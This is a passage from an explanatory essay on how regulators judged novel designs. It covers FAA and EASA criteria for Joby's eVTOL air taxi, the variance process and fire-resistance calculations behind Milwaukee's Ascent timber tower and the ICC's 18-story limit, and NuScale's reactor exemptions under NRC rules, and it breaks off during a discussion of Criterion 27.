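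The proposed rule against unintended departures from controlled flight referred to a critical loss of thrust. The FAA had not intended to require a hazardous test, but agreed that this wording would do so for an aircraft that can take off vertically. The final rule instead refers to a "sudden change of thrust", meaning the brief changes that a pilot or flight computer commands in normal operation.

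Several other requirements contained assumptions that were easy to overlook until someone applied them to this aircraft:

| Older assumption | Why it did not fit | What the FAA did |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot can control thrust manually if the automatic system fails | A pilot might be unable to manage six engines and propellers individually | Dropped the failure probability that depended on manual backup |
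| An engine fire burns kerosene or aviation gasoline | Batteries create different fire threats | Allowed for new kinds of fire zone |
| Stored fuel can become contaminated | Electrical energy cannot become contaminated in that way | Left out the contamination rule and relied on the rule for an uninterrupted supply |
| The pilot needs a particular set of trim indications | Computerized controls may trim the aircraft differently | Required whatever trim information safe operation needs |

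An engineer who knew the aircraft could find the stuck-mount failure without having read any regulation. To explain why the old rule was inadequate, the engineer would also need to know something about what its drafters had assumed, which is not clear from the phrase "loss of thrust." The FAA has now published that explanation in the preamble to Joby's criteria, where later designers can read it, but in 2022 they would have had to infer it or ask someone who knew. Even the FAA's specialists had reused the phrase until outsiders objected.

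### The European alternative

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) faced the same problem in 2017, when companies began asking it to certify aircraft that were neither ordinary airplanes nor ordinary helicopters. It published its first requirements in July 2019, almost five years before the FAA finished Joby's. EASA calls them a special condition, but they cover a whole class of aircraft. The second issue, *Special Condition for small-category VTOL-capable aircraft* (2024), applies to designs with up to nine passenger seats and a takeoff mass of up to 5,700 kilograms (about 12,570 pounds).

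Both regulators have two levels of approval. The FAA first proposed only one, then added the higher level after EASA, Airbus, the Air Line Pilots Association and others asked for a stricter safety target.

| Level | Capability after a serious failure | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| FAA essential | Land safely, though not necessarily at the planned site or an alternate | The minimum for approval |
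| FAA increased | Continue to the planned destination or an alternate | Optional |
| EASA Basic | Make a controlled emergency landing | Other flights, away from congested areas |
| EASA Enhanced | Continue to the destination or a diversion site chosen in advance | Commercial passenger flights and any flight over a congested area |

EASA also sets numerical targets for catastrophic failures. *Special Condition VTOL* (Tauszig, 2024), an EASA engineer's account of the requirements, compares these targets with the agency's targets for small airplanes. The figures below are the highest acceptable probabilities per flight hour.

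| Passengers | Small airplanes | EASA Basic | EASA Enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 2–6 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 7–9 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

In Europe, a four-passenger air taxi would have to be certified in the Enhanced category, so its safety target would be 100 times as strict as the one for a small airplane carrying as many passengers. Tauszig says the target is stricter because the technology differs too much from that of older small airplanes for their safety record to justify the same target, and because surveys and consultations showed that the public expected a high level of safety.

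The targets also determine which failures a designer must plan for. Tauszig imagines an aircraft with eight independent batteries, each of which fails about once in 10,000 flight hours. The chance that two particular batteries fail in the same hour is about 1 in 100 million, which is too likely to ignore under the Enhanced category. The chance for three is about 1 in a trillion, which is rare enough to ignore. The designer must therefore show that the aircraft can reach a suitable landing site from any point in the flight after two batteries fail.

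EASA compared its safety targets with the death rates of other transport. Its simulations of city flights gave 0.83 deaths per billion passenger-kilometers at the strictest target and 8.3 at the next one down. The European averages are 2.7 for cars, 0.23 for buses and 0.06 for airliners. EASA concluded that only the strictest target was acceptable for commercial passengers. However, the simulations count only random system failures, while the figures for existing transport include every cause. Tauszig notes that, in conventional aviation, operational causes are thought to make the overall level of safety about ten times worse. If the same held for air taxis, the strictest target would correspond to roughly 8 deaths per billion passenger-kilometers, about three times the figure for cars.

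The FAA put no such numerical targets in Joby's criteria, although several commenters asked for them. It replied that its existing standards for airplanes and helicopters don't contain them either. They appear in guidance and industry standards, which offer one way to comply, and the FAA expected to have to modify these for powered-lift aircraft. Joby and the FAA therefore settle the target at a later stage, so its absence from the criteria doesn't show that Joby has an easier one.

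The regulators also differed over single failures. EASA requires that no single failure be catastrophic. Regulators had usually left this to guidance, but EASA made it a formal objective because extra engines and batteries add safety only if the aircraft can survive the failure of one. The FAA again declined to add to its system rules a requirement that its existing standards left to guidance. It did add the requirement for the aircraft's structure, and in 2024 EASA revised its own structural rule to align the wording with the FAA's and allow a common interpretation.

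Much of the disagreement comes from what each regulator was trying to write. Section 21.17(b) required the FAA to match the safety of existing standards for one particular design, and the FAA often rejected European wording, saying that those standards had no equivalent. EASA was writing for many designs at once and explained in the first issue that it wanted fair competition and clarity for future applicants. It also linked its categories to the kind of flight. The FAA approves operations separately, so it defined what the aircraft could do and left its permitted uses to another process.

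The difference in scope may also explain a less obvious disagreement about emergency landings. The FAA requires aircraft to be able to make an emergency landing after any insufficiency of thrust, and it describes the European levels as including the same ability. EASA's guidance is narrower. Basic category aircraft must be able to make such a landing after failures short of catastrophic, while manufacturers of Enhanced category aircraft "could" publish procedures for catastrophic failures.

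Under the FAA's definition, a powered-lift aircraft has a wing or similar surface that supports it in cruise, so it can probably glide for much of its flight. EASA considered dividing aircraft by whether they had wings, but decided against it to treat all designs alike. Its 2018 draft acknowledged that some aircraft might be unable to autorotate or glide after losing thrust, so EASA could hardly have required every aircraft in the class to do so. It therefore had to depend more on catastrophic failures being extremely rare.

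### General guidance and the state of certification

In July 2025, the FAA drew on its experience with Joby and similar projects to issue general guidance, which includes ready-made criteria for battery-powered designs of up to 12,500 pounds with no more than six passenger seats. Earlier applicants had to wait while the FAA published criteria for their particular aircraft and considered public comments. A new applicant can skip that step if the FAA finds that the ready-made criteria suit the design without additions or changes. Otherwise, the agency must still propose criteria for that aircraft and invite comments.

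An applicant may also propose criteria that the FAA approved for an earlier powered-lift design, including a competitor's, but the agency will check whether they are still up to date. Niles reports in *FAA Issues Certification Blueprint To AAM Manufacturers* that Joby welcomed the guidance and said it aligned with the company's own approach.

The guidance only partly replaces case-by-case work, since each applicant must still propose its own means of compliance. It also predates any commercial eVTOL service. As of December 1, 2026, no eVTOL had earned an FAA type certificate, according to *The year in eVTOLs* (2026), from the trade publication Aviation International News. Uber's air taxi division had expected to start services in 2023. Joby, which acquired the division in 2021, aimed for 2024, and manufacturers later moved their targets to 2025 and then 2026.

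AIN's *Joby and Archer Push eVTOL Passenger Flights to 2027* (2026) reports where Joby stood after its earnings call on November 4. The company had flown its first piloted transition from hover to wing-borne flight in April 2025. It expects FAA pilots to begin training on its aircraft in the first half of 2027 and then start the flight tests that count toward certification. Joby says these tests typically take six to 18 months, so if they began in mid-2027, they would finish between about the end of that year and the end of 2028.

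Joby's first paying passengers could fly before the FAA has decided whether the JAS4-1 meets the criteria. A federal pilot program lets companies fly selected missions before their aircraft are certified, and Joby says it may carry paying passengers once FAA test pilots have started flying its aircraft for certification. The company now expects commercial operations to begin under the program in 2027, although its latest securities filing still gave 2026 as the target for carrying its first passengers.

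## Tall timber buildings in Portland and Milwaukee

In the United States, a developer with an unusual building has to persuade the city where it will stand, whereas a company certifying an aircraft deals with a single national regulator. Designers of tall timber buildings had to persuade city officials in Portland, Oregon, and Milwaukee, Wisconsin, while a national committee was working out general rules for such buildings.

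Mass timber means columns, beams and panels of solid or glued wood above a minimum thickness, unlike the light studs of an ordinary American house. Glulam is made of boards glued together with their grain running the same way, and is used for columns and beams. Cross-laminated timber (CLT) has alternate layers at right angles and is used for floors and walls. In a fire, the surface of a thick timber chars and insulates the wood beneath, so the core can keep carrying weight, but the timber also burns as fuel.

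### The 85-foot limit

Before its 2021 edition, the International Building Code limited timber buildings to 85 feet. The construction magazine Engineering News-Record (ENR) attributes the limit largely to concern for firefighters.

The International Code Council (ICC) publishes the code. *ICC Ad Hoc Committee on Tall Wood Buildings Responds to Concerns Raised* (2018) explains how firefighting changes with a building's height. Most fire departments' ladders can reach up to about 80 feet. Above that, crews must climb the stairs or take elevators, then connect their hoses to standpipes, the fixed pipes that carry water up the building. The code sets the next threshold at 420 feet to leave a margin below the greatest height one fire engine can supply. An engine can pump at 300 pounds per square inch (psi), and the highest outlet needs 100 psi, which leaves 200 psi to lift the water. Each foot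 of height uses 0.433 psi, so one engine can supply a standpipe to about 461 feet.

Neither threshold depends on the building's material. Ladders reach no higher on a concrete building than on a timber one, yet the code sets no height limit for some concrete buildings. A special limit for timber makes sense only if a timber building is more dangerous once crews are inside, because the structure might feed the fire or collapse around them. But this is an inference. The committee observed that 80 feet "correlates" with the reach of ladders, which doesn't establish why anyone chose 85 feet for timber. Designers who wanted to build higher had to base their arguments on a purpose they had partly inferred themselves.

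### Section 104.11 and the Framework building

Section 104.11 of the code allows an alternative material, design or method if the building official finds that it is satisfactory and "complies with the intent of the provisions". This is the legal basis for the six-part application that the designers of the garage beside the railway used, which includes an analysis of the rule's intent. Malinowski and Klein warn that the section can't be used to waive a requirement, so an applicant who wants to exceed the height limit must show that a taller timber building achieves the limit's purpose.

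The designers of Framework, a 12-story, 148-foot timber building in Portland, used this route. They chose a 12-story concrete building as the benchmark and used fire and earthquake engineering to argue that theirs would perform as well. A $1.5 million federal prize for tall wood buildings paid for two-hour fire tests on CLT, and federal grants paid for a fire test on a loaded beam-to-column joint. The city issued a building permit in 2017, but the project ran out of funding and was never built.

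Portland's approval didn't bind Milwaukee, but the work behind it still produced evidence that Milwaukee could examine. The Milwaukee team reused the CLT test results and the joint design, and hired Framework's fire engineer, David Barber of the engineering firm Arup, as its expert.

### Ascent's legal route

Ascent is a 25-story apartment building in Milwaukee, completed in 2022. It is 284 feet tall, with 19 timber stories on top of a six-story concrete parking garage. Concrete shafts around the stairs and elevators run the full height and resist the wind.

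Accounts of its approval seem to conflict. Three of its engineers, Fernandez, Komp and Peronto, write that the team and the city agreed on an approach "based in part" on section 104.11. City officials told ENR that the team couldn't use that section. Wisconsin adopts most of the International Building Code but leaves out the first chapter, which contains section 104.11. Milwaukee could grant variances from the state's code but couldn't add the missing chapter, so its officials advised the team to apply for variances from the rules on timber buildings.

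The two accounts are compatible. Fernandez and colleagues also say that the final approval consisted of several variances. *DSPS Secretary Dawn Crim Assembles Mass Timber Task Force*, an announcement by the state agency responsible for the code that Urban Milwaukee published, says the same. The variances gave the team legal permission, but its argument for them apparently followed section 104.11. In principle, a variance lets a builder depart from a rule, while an alternative under section 104.11 counts as complying with it. The Milwaukee team still had to show that its building would be as safe in a fire as a noncombustible one.

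The height variance required sprinklers throughout the building and the fire ratings of the code's most fire-resistant class, with some reductions permitted. The columns needed a three-hour rating, and the beams and floors needed a two-hour rating.

### From "equivalent" to inches of wood

A fire-resistance rating is how long part of a building withstands a standard test fire. Timber and concrete can have the same rating, so the team and the city could use it to compare the two materials. Drywall could provide the rating wherever it covered the timber, but the architects wanted to leave half of the timber visible. A visible column has to be thick enough to lose its outer layer in a fire and still hold up the building.

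American engineers already had a way to calculate that sacrificial layer, but the supporting research covered only two hours of fire. The structural engineers therefore arranged tests at the Forest Products Laboratory, a federal research center in Madison, Wisconsin, where researchers burned unprotected glulam columns of European and American wood for up to three and a half hours. Laura Hasburgh, an engineer at the laboratory, said nobody had previously run tests to validate charring rates beyond two hours.

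The calculation comes from the National Design Specification, the American standard for timber design, and the American Wood Council's *Calculating the Fire Resistance of Wood Members and Assemblies* (2026) explains its derivation. Charring is fastest early in a fire. A researcher named White fitted a curve to 40 tests on wood slabs, in which the time taken to char to a given depth was proportional to that depth raised to the power 1.23. Turning this around gives the depth for a given time:

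char depth = β × t^0.813

Here t is the time in hours and β is the depth charred in the first hour, which American designers usually take as 1.5 inches. For structural purposes, they then add 20 percent to account for faster charring at corners, where heat arrives from two sides, and for a zone of hot, weakened wood next to the char. WoodWorks' *Using char methods to demonstrate fire resistance of exposed wood members* explains that the calculation assumes this zone has no strength.

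For a three-hour fire, 3^0.813 is about 2.44. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 3.7 inches of char, and adding 20 percent gives 4.4 inches. The same steps for shorter fires give the other rows.

| Time in the fire | Char depth | Depth assumed lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.5 inches | 1.8 inches |
| 2 hours | 2.6 inches | 3.2 inches |
| 3 hours | 3.7 inches | 4.4 inches |

ENR reported that Ascent's exposed columns would have a sacrificial layer 4 inches thick, which is more than the predicted char but slightly less than the full allowance. The magazine may have rounded the figure, or the engineers may have used a lower char rate than usual. A char depth of about 1.36 inches in the first hour would give a full allowance of 4 inches.

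The burn tests mattered because the engineers were applying a charring formula beyond the range of the data behind it. If wood had kept charring at its first-hour rate, the columns would have needed an allowance of 5.4 inches on each exposed face. John Peronto, one of the structural engineers, said the tests showed slower burning in the third hour than in the second. The formula also predicts this slowdown, from about 1.1 inches of char in the second hour to 1.0 in the third.

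An extra inch matters a great deal on a small column. Ascent's columns range from 16 to 42 inches wide. After three hours of fire on all sides, a square 16-inch column would have a sound core only 7.2 inches wide, or 20 percent of its original area. A 42-inch column would keep 62 percent. Columns can lose wood without failing because engineers normally load them to only a fraction of their strength, but the smaller ones would need a very light load. Wherever the timber would be hidden anyway, the engineers used drywall instead of extra wood, which kept those columns smaller and cheaper.

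The columns carried no load during the fire tests, so the researchers measured how much wood was lost and the engineers calculated whether the rest would hold. This is a reasonable division of work, since the strength of sound timber is well known, but it differs from burning a loaded column until it fails. A rating also measures how long a column lasts, not how much fuel it adds to the fire, so two columns could both earn three hours while one made the fire considerably worse. The Milwaukee team had shown equivalence in endurance but still had to deal with the extra fuel by other means.

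Joints raised a separate problem, because heat can enter the gap where a beam meets a column. No commercial connector had a tested two-hour fire rating, so the team used the joint from Framework wherever the connection would be exposed. *Quantifying charring and temperature rise of gaps in glulam beam-to-column connections* (Garrett, Fischer and Hasburgh, 2026) tested gaps of up to 8 millimeters and found that wider gaps led to deeper charring. With gaps under 6 millimeters, the average temperature at the hidden connection rose by no more than 139°C. The American design factors published in 2024 predicted the char depth accurately, but those in a draft European standard underestimated it.

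### The commissioner and the fire officials

In May 2018, early in the design, the Ascent team went to see Preston Cole, Milwaukee's commissioner of neighborhood services and its top building official. "If he wasn't into it, no way would we go forward," the architect, Jason Korb, told ENR. Cole was a forester by profession and liked the idea of a timber showcase in the largest city in a wood-producing state. That July, he told the committee that reviews variances to find a way to get the building "across the finish line" without compromising public safety.

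Cole supported the project but had not approved it when he left in January 2019 to run the state's natural resources department. Korb recalled that the team "had a scare". Cole's successor, Erica Roberts, was also enthusiastic and granted the variance in July 2020.

It's hard to know how much Cole's support affected the outcome. Roberts approved the building after Cole had left, which suggests the case didn't depend on him. But both commissioners liked tall timber, so it's unclear what a skeptical commissioner would have done with the same evidence. Cole's view did affect whether the project continued. The burn tests came more than a year after that first meeting, and by Korb's account the team would have stopped if Cole had opposed the idea.

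Two senior fire officials had at least as much influence. They sat on the ten-person variance committee as guest advisers, which Fernandez and colleagues call unusual. Mark Gardetto, a city fire protection engineer on the committee, said that without the fire department's approval "the petition would have been denied".

The two fire officials started out doubtful. Aaron Lipski, the acting fire chief, spoke of the "seeming lunacy of building a high-rise out of wood", but said that test results and international data had overcome his doubts. The Ascent team didn't know that the other official, Erich Roden, had already learned something about mass timber through the testing company UL and the firefighters' union. A designer who assumed that the fire department was unfamiliar with the material would have been poorly prepared to meet its officials.

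The committee's worries went well beyond the columns. It wanted to know how crews would fight a fire during construction, whether the stairs and hallways would stay usable, and whether the sprinklers could lose their water. The team agreed to these measures:

- a temporary standpipe in the elevator shaft from the start of timber construction
- two water supplies for the sprinklers and standpipes
- concrete stairwells, and gypsum protection in the public hallways
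- extra smoke detection in every apartment

Roden said these measures dealt with most of the operational concerns and proved that the developer was willing to build safely, so he was judging the applicant as well as the building. An engineer could have predicted most of the measures by thinking about how a fire crew works, but might not have expected that agreeing to them would also build trust.

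These accounts come from people who had recently succeeded together and were speaking to a trade magazine, so they may make the process sound smoother than it was. It is still credible that the process depended on particular people, since the architect had little reason to make up a scare about one official changing jobs.

### Six objectives and five fires

The International Code Council set up its Ad Hoc Committee on Tall Wood Buildings in December 2015, before either city gave approval. Its members included engineers, architects, building and fire officials, testing laboratories and representatives of the materials industries. They set out six performance objectives at their first meeting, before settling on any building heights.

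In its second reply to critics, also titled *ICC Ad Hoc Committee on Tall Wood Buildings Responds to Concerns Raised*, the International Code Council's committee matched each objective with evidence or a proposed requirement. The table shortens the wording.

| Objective | How the committee said its proposals met it |
|---|---|
| No collapse if a fire burns all its fuel without sprinklers | The test structure survived such fires |
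| No unusual heat radiation that could ignite neighboring buildings | Outer walls get 40 minutes of noncombustible protection |
| No unusual risk of ignition from a fire next door | The same protection, with almost no combustible cladding |
| No unusual problems of access for the fire department | Crews would have met no abnormal conditions in the test corridor; stairs above 12 stories must be noncombustible |
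| Exits that protect people for as long as escape takes, plus a margin | The ordinary exit rules, with extra protection for stairs |
| Very reliable fire suppression, especially where evacuation is slow or collapse more likely | Two water mains above 120 feet, against 420 feet for other buildings |

Three of the six objectives use the word "unusual" or "unusually", so they require only that a building be no worse than existing ones. The first sets a standard that doesn't depend on existing buildings, but it applies only to "reasonable scenarios", and someone has to decide what is reasonable. The objectives are still a large improvement on a bare figure of 85 feet, because anyone who wants to depart from the timber rules can now read what those rules are supposed to achieve.

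The committee then needed to know whether real timber rooms would meet the objectives, so it helped plan five full-scale fire tests at a federal laboratory in Beltsville, Maryland. The test building had a one-bedroom apartment on each of two levels, with a corridor leading to a stair. Three tests ran without sprinklers and with the window openings clear from the start, to give the fire plenty of air. Each of these fires reached about 20 megawatts, stayed within the area where it began and died out once the contents had burned.

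### Objections and replies

The proposals drew dozens of objections. This section relies mainly on the committee's own summaries of them, which may be milder than the critics' original statements.

Some critics pointed out that most ladder trucks can't reach above the seventh floor. The committee replied that this is true of every high-rise, whatever its material, and that it had strengthened the requirements for stairs and elevator shafts because crews would depend on them. That answers the objection about ladders but doesn't address fire departments with few firefighters, which would struggle to get crews upstairs quickly. The committee said that each jurisdiction would have to plan for its own resources and urged designers to involve the fire service from the beginning.

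Others objected that the fire tests included no wind. The committee called this a "red herring", answering that standard fire tests for other materials don't include wind either, that wind makes results hard to reproduce, and that air had rushed into the test fires at almost 15 miles an hour. The comparison with other materials is fair only if wind worsens a timber fire no more than it worsens a fire in a concrete building, and none of the tests measured that. The open windows in the tests are better evidence for the committee's position, because they gave the fire far more air than a closed room would.

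The objection about adhesives concerned a real weakness of CLT. If the glue between layers fails in a fire, charred layers can fall away and expose fresh wood, so the fire may grow again instead of dying out, which would undermine the first objective. The committee relied on a 2018 revision of the CLT manufacturing standard, which set a minimum performance for the glue. Canadian researchers repeated earlier American fire tests with the improved material, and the committee says the results confirmed the new requirement. The code proposals then required CLT panels to be labeled as meeting a standard for performance in heat.

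One critic calculated that a six-inch wall charring from both sides at an inch an hour would have only two inches left after two hours. The committee replied that engineers calculate this loss in advance and make the wall thick enough to allow for it. The formula used for Ascent's columns gives a greater loss, 3.2 inches from each side, which would leave nothing of the wall. An engineer who did this calculation would know that the wall was too thin or needed a noncombustible covering.

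The same critic said that charring wood adds fuel. The committee agreed and proposed limiting how much timber a tall building could leave exposed. In full-scale comparisons, it found that the amounts of timber its proposals allowed made a negligible difference to the burning rate.

Another complaint was that two stories can't represent 18. The committee argued that a fire confined to one apartment behaves the same way on any floor. That seems right, but a fire that escapes the apartment is more dangerous in a taller building because people on the upper floors take much longer to leave. The committee addressed that risk through the water supply and the stairs.

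### How the limit became 18 stories

The resulting code, published in 2020 as the 2021 edition, divides mass timber into three new types and keeps traditional heavy timber as a fourth. The figures below come from the proposals in the International Code Council's *403.3.2 High rise sprinkler water supply*. The heights and story counts are for office buildings with sprinklers.

| Type | Height | Stories | Rating of main frame | Exposed timber |
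|---|---|---|---|---|
| IV-A | 270 feet | 18 | 3 hours | None |
| IV-B | 180 feet | 12 | 2 hours | Limited areas of walls and ceilings |
| IV-C | 85 feet | 9 | 2 hours | Mostly exposed |
| IV-HT (heavy timber) | 85 feet | 6 | Set by the size of the timbers | Exposed |

The committee started with the middle of this scale, Type IV-B, and matched it with Type I-B, an existing class of noncombustible building that could already rise to 180 feet and 12 stories. The code lets builders of Type I-B high-rises reduce fire ratings from two hours to one in some circumstances. The committee refused that reduction for timber, and concluded that two-hour timber with some wood exposed should be allowed the same height as one-hour concrete or steel.

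Type IV-A had the same ratings as Type I-A, the noncombustible class with no height limit. The committee wouldn't allow unlimited height for timber, so it multiplied the Type IV-B limits by 1.5, which gave 270 feet and 18 stories.

The factor of 1.5 did not come from a fire test. An early proposal had allowed 360 feet and 24 stories, double the Type IV-B figures, and the committee reduced it after what it called "initial feedback". The argument from water pressure would have supported any height up to 420 feet. The committee had good evidence that protected timber could go well above 85 feet, but it set the exact limit by judging how much caution other people would want. An engineer could not have calculated the 18-story limit from the six objectives and all the test results.

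The committee adjusted the figures for other uses one at a time. It tested only apartments, and relied on the code's existing lower limits for factories and hospitals to account for their different dangers. Hospitals, where many patients can't leave without help, got no extra height.

The general rule turned out stricter than Milwaukee's decision. Type IV-A limits buildings to 270 feet and 18 stories and allows no exposed timber. Ascent exceeds both limits, and half its timber is exposed. The two decisions may both have been right, because Milwaukee's officials were judging one building with a fire department they knew, and they required features specific to that building. The committee was writing for thousands of places, some with very small fire departments, and couldn't rely on a similar review in each. WoodWorks (2026), an American organization that advises designers on wood construction,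 still gave the 18-story limit for Type IV-A in March 2026.

### Wisconsin's guidebook

Michael Mazmanian, a Milwaukee building official, told ENR that the 2021 timber rules would change little in the city for several years. Even an applicant who followed them exactly would need a variance, because the rules differed from the code then in force in Wisconsin.

The state agency set up a task force to write guidance for such cases. The agency expected to finish it by the end of 2021, according to BizTimes' *Wisconsin DSPS expects new mass timber guidelines for commercial building code update* (2021). Task force members were still discussing a draft labeled "2025 Edition" in December 2025, according to the agenda for their December 9 meeting in the Wisconsin Department of Safety and Professional Services' *Mass Timber Task Force* (2025).

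The draft is based heavily on Ascent, and its authors come from both sides of that approval. They include Korb, the architect; Jordan Komp, one of the structural engineers; Hasburgh, who worked on the burn tests; and Mazmanian and Roden, who worked for the city. The draft records much of what the Ascent team had to discover.

Their procedure calls for the applicant to name each code section at issue and explain its intent, as in an application under section 104.11. It recommends that designs follow the International Code Council committee's six objectives. Wisconsin's rules include a provision similar to section 104.11. It permits materials that meet the intent of the state code if the state agency approves them in writing. The draft cites this provision as part of its justification.

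The draft recommends a two-hour fire rating for the main frame of buildings up to 180 feet or 12 stories, and a three-hour rating above that. It refers designers to the three-hour charring data now available for Douglas fir and for American and European spruce. Unlike the 2021 code, it sets no direct limit on exposed timber as long as the structure achieves its ratings. This is closer to what Milwaukee approved, but it gives less weight to the fuel that exposed wood adds. The draft partly compensates by requiring sprinklers in every mass timber building and recommending that designers consider backup systems when they go beyond the ordinary rules.

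The official still has much discretion, deciding whether a project needs an outside fire engineer or a panel of reviewers, and can reject the proposed review process before considering the building itself. The first step in the draft is a meeting with the building official and the fire department while the design is still a concept. The Ascent team went to see Cole at roughly the same stage.

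## The NuScale reactor's exemptions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's commercial reactors, has a written test for exemptions from its rules, whereas Milwaukee's officials worked out how to judge a timber tower as they went along. Part of the NRC's test depends on what the rule is for.

NuScale Power, an Oregon company, has relied heavily on exemptions. Each of its reactor modules holds the core and steam generators in one steel vessel, inside a compact steel containment that sits in a pool of water. The cooling water circulates without pumps, because hot water rises from the core, loses its heat and sinks. If the plant loses electricity, valves move to their safe positions, and the module passes its heat to the pool by convection, evaporation and condensation. Engineers call such a design passive. NuScale's first version produced 50 megawatts of electricity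 (MWe) per module, with up to 12 modules in a plant. The later version produces 77 MWe per module, with up to six modules.

### Criteria for larger plants, and the test for leaving them

The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, added the General Design Criteria to its regulations in 1971. They set minimum requirements for water-cooled plants similar to those the commission had already permitted, which were larger than NuScale's modules and relied on pumps. According to the introduction to the criteria, some may not be necessary or appropriate for other water-cooled designs, but applicants must identify and justify every departure. NuScale therefore had to start with the whole list and justify exemptions from particular rules, whereas the FAA chose which existing rules to include for Joby's air taxi.

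Section 50.12 of the NRC's regulations governs those arguments. The NRC may grant an exemption if it finds that:

- the law authorizes it
- it will not present an undue risk to public health and safety
- it is consistent with the common defense and security
- at least one of six "special circumstances" is present

One special circumstance is that applying the rule would not serve its "underlying purpose" or would not be necessary to achieve it. The others cover conflicts with other NRC rules, unusual hardship or cost, a safety benefit that makes up for any loss of safety, temporary relief, and important circumstances that the NRC did not consider when it adopted the rule.

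An applicant therefore has to show more than that a substitute serves the old rule's purpose. The substitute might do that and still introduce a new danger, which the separate finding on public health and safety is meant to catch. Even a safe design gets no exemption unless the applicant can point to a special circumstance.

For the 77 MWe design, NuScale (2025) submitted 18 exemption requests, some covering several rules. It usually took a rule's purpose from the rule itself or from documents the NRC published when adopting it. Four of the simpler requests illustrate this.

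| Requirement | Purpose | NuScale's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Vents at the high points of the cooling system | Keep trapped gas from blocking natural circulation | Gas collects outside the cooling path or escapes into the containment when emergency cooling starts |
| A supply of extra water for small leaks | Keep the fuel within its limits despite the leak | The module closes off connected pipes and keeps enough of its own water |
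| Separate equipment to stop the turbine if the reactor fails to shut down | Reduce the risk from a single fault that disables the shutdown system | The protection system has different kinds of equipment built in, and the turbine trip isn't needed to keep the risk below the NRC's target |
| Tests for brittleness in the reactor vessel | Guard against steel that neutrons and heat have weakened | The lower vessel is a type of stainless steel that is much less susceptible |

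The vessel rule uses a reference temperature that engineers can calculate for the steels in older vessels but not for NuScale's stainless steel, so the company could not comply with the rule as written.

NuScale also requested an exemption from the rule requiring instruments that measure hydrogen in the containment after an accident. In 2020, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts established by law, noted that using these instruments in the first NuScale design would mean reopening a sealed containment and circulating its gas through piping that did not meet the highest safety standard. Complying with the rule could therefore have created a path for a leak. For the later design, NuScale added a device that combines hydrogen with oxygen without power or moving parts, and argued that the instruments were no longer needed.

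Some exemptions are little more than formalities. According to *Reactor*, a chapter of the NRC staff's safety evaluation of the 77 MWe design, NuScale needed an exemption to use the zirconium alloy M5 for its fuel rods. The staff had approved the alloy years earlier, but the regulation did not list it. American builders had the same problem with cross-linked polyethylene pipe.

### Criterion 17: power that nothing needs

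Criterion 17 requires two electric power systems, one on site and one connected to the grid. Each must be able, on its own, to keep the fuel within its limits during ordinary disturbances, and to keep the core cool and the containment intact in an accident. The grid connection needs two physically independent circuits, and one must be available within seconds of a loss-of-coolant accident. These requirements make sense for a plant that cools its core with electric pumps.

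NuScale had little need to infer the purpose of the power requirement, because the criterion states what the power is supposed to achieve. The company argued that its design serves that purpose without power.

In *Electric Power*, another chapter of the evaluation, the NRC staff checked this claim for each power source. None of NuScale's accident analyses relied on the grid or on the plant's own alternating current, so the staff found that the reactor needed neither source to shut down safely or to deal with an accident. The staff then found that the exemption met all four parts of the test. It was legal because the regulations allow exemptions. Removing the requirement would not worsen any accident the plant must withstand or create new ways for one to start, and it would not change plant security. Finally, the purpose of Criterion 17, which the staff described as ensuring enough power for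 the safety functions, did not require power that those functions never use.

The batteries were less straightforward. After a loss of alternating current, they hold the emergency cooling valves shut for at least 24 hours to prevent unnecessary opening. If the batteries fail, the valves open and emergency cooling begins. NuScale analyzed accidents with the batteries lost at the start and working throughout, and reported acceptable results for both. It argued that it did not have to assume a battery failure partway through, since nothing in those accidents would cause one.

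The staff agreed that the batteries were not "safety-related", the legal category for equipment that a plant relies on in an accident to contain the coolant, shut the reactor down or limit a release. But it considered them "important to safety" because they help keep the fuel within its limits, and it accepted the design with higher quality standards for the batteries and controls on their availability.

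The evaluation is inconsistent on this point. The staff described the batteries as important to safety, but wrote a few pages later that the design does not rely on power for any safety-related or important-to-safety function. The difference matters because Criterion 17 refers to equipment "important to safety". Most likely, the staff thought the remaining risk was small enough to manage through quality and availability, then summarized its conclusion too broadly. Even here, where everyone agreed on the rule's purpose, someone had to judge how reliable a useful but nonessential battery should be.

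The approval also came with a legal condition, because NuScale had applied for approval of a standard design, not for a license to build a plant. The staff found that the exemption would be justified for a company that later applies to build one if the company requests the exemption, shows that it applies, and has not changed the design in a way that undermines the reasons for it. This gives a future NuScale customer more to rely on than Milwaukee had with timber, since Milwaukee could study Portland's work but had to decide for itself.

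### How a cooled reactor can restart

Criterion 27 caused a much longer dispute, which began with the physics of a small core.

A reactor is critical when each fission causes, on average, exactly one more, so the chain reaction sustains itself. Control rods absorb neutrons and make the core subcritical, which stops the chain reaction, although the radioactive products of earlier fissions still give off heat. Water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons cause more fissions. Cold water is denser and usually slows them better, so cooling a shut-down reactor can push it back toward criticality.

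Designers must assume that the most effective control rod assembly sticks outside the core when the others drop in. NuScale's core has only 16 control rod assemblies, so losing one removes on average about 6 percent of the rods' combined effect, compared with 2 percent in a large reactor with about 50. Losing the most effective assembly removes a larger share than the average.

As a backup, the emergency cooling systems in large water-cooled plants pump in water containing boron, which absorbs neutrons and keeps the core subcritical as it cools. The emergency system in NuScale's first design instead released steam into the containment, where the steam condensed and flowed back to the core. Adding no water made the system simpler, but it also removed the boron injection that other plants depend on. The module could still add boron with other equipment, but that equipment was not safety-related,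 so NuScale couldn't count on it in the accident analysis.

The reactor could therefore return to power in this way:

1. An accident shuts the reactor down, and one control rod assembly sticks out of the core.
2. The passive systems remove heat faster than the fission products generate it, so the water cools.
3. The colder water allows more fissions, until the chain reaction resumes.
4. The new power warms the water, which restrains the chain reaction. Power settles where the passive systems can carry away all the heat.

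NuScale considered the event tolerable because the reactor would run at low power and need no operator or electricity to cool it. The event was also possible only at a point in the fuel cycle when cold water had a strong enough effect. NuScale estimated the probability of the event at less than one in a million per module per year.

### Two readings of one sentence

Criterion 27 requires systems that can work with "poison addition by the emergency core cooling system" to keep "reliably controlling reactivity changes", so that the plant can still cool the core after an accident. They must do this with a margin for stuck rods. "Poison" means a neutron absorber such as boron, and reactivity measures how far the core is from criticality. The criterion does not mention keeping the reactor subcritical.

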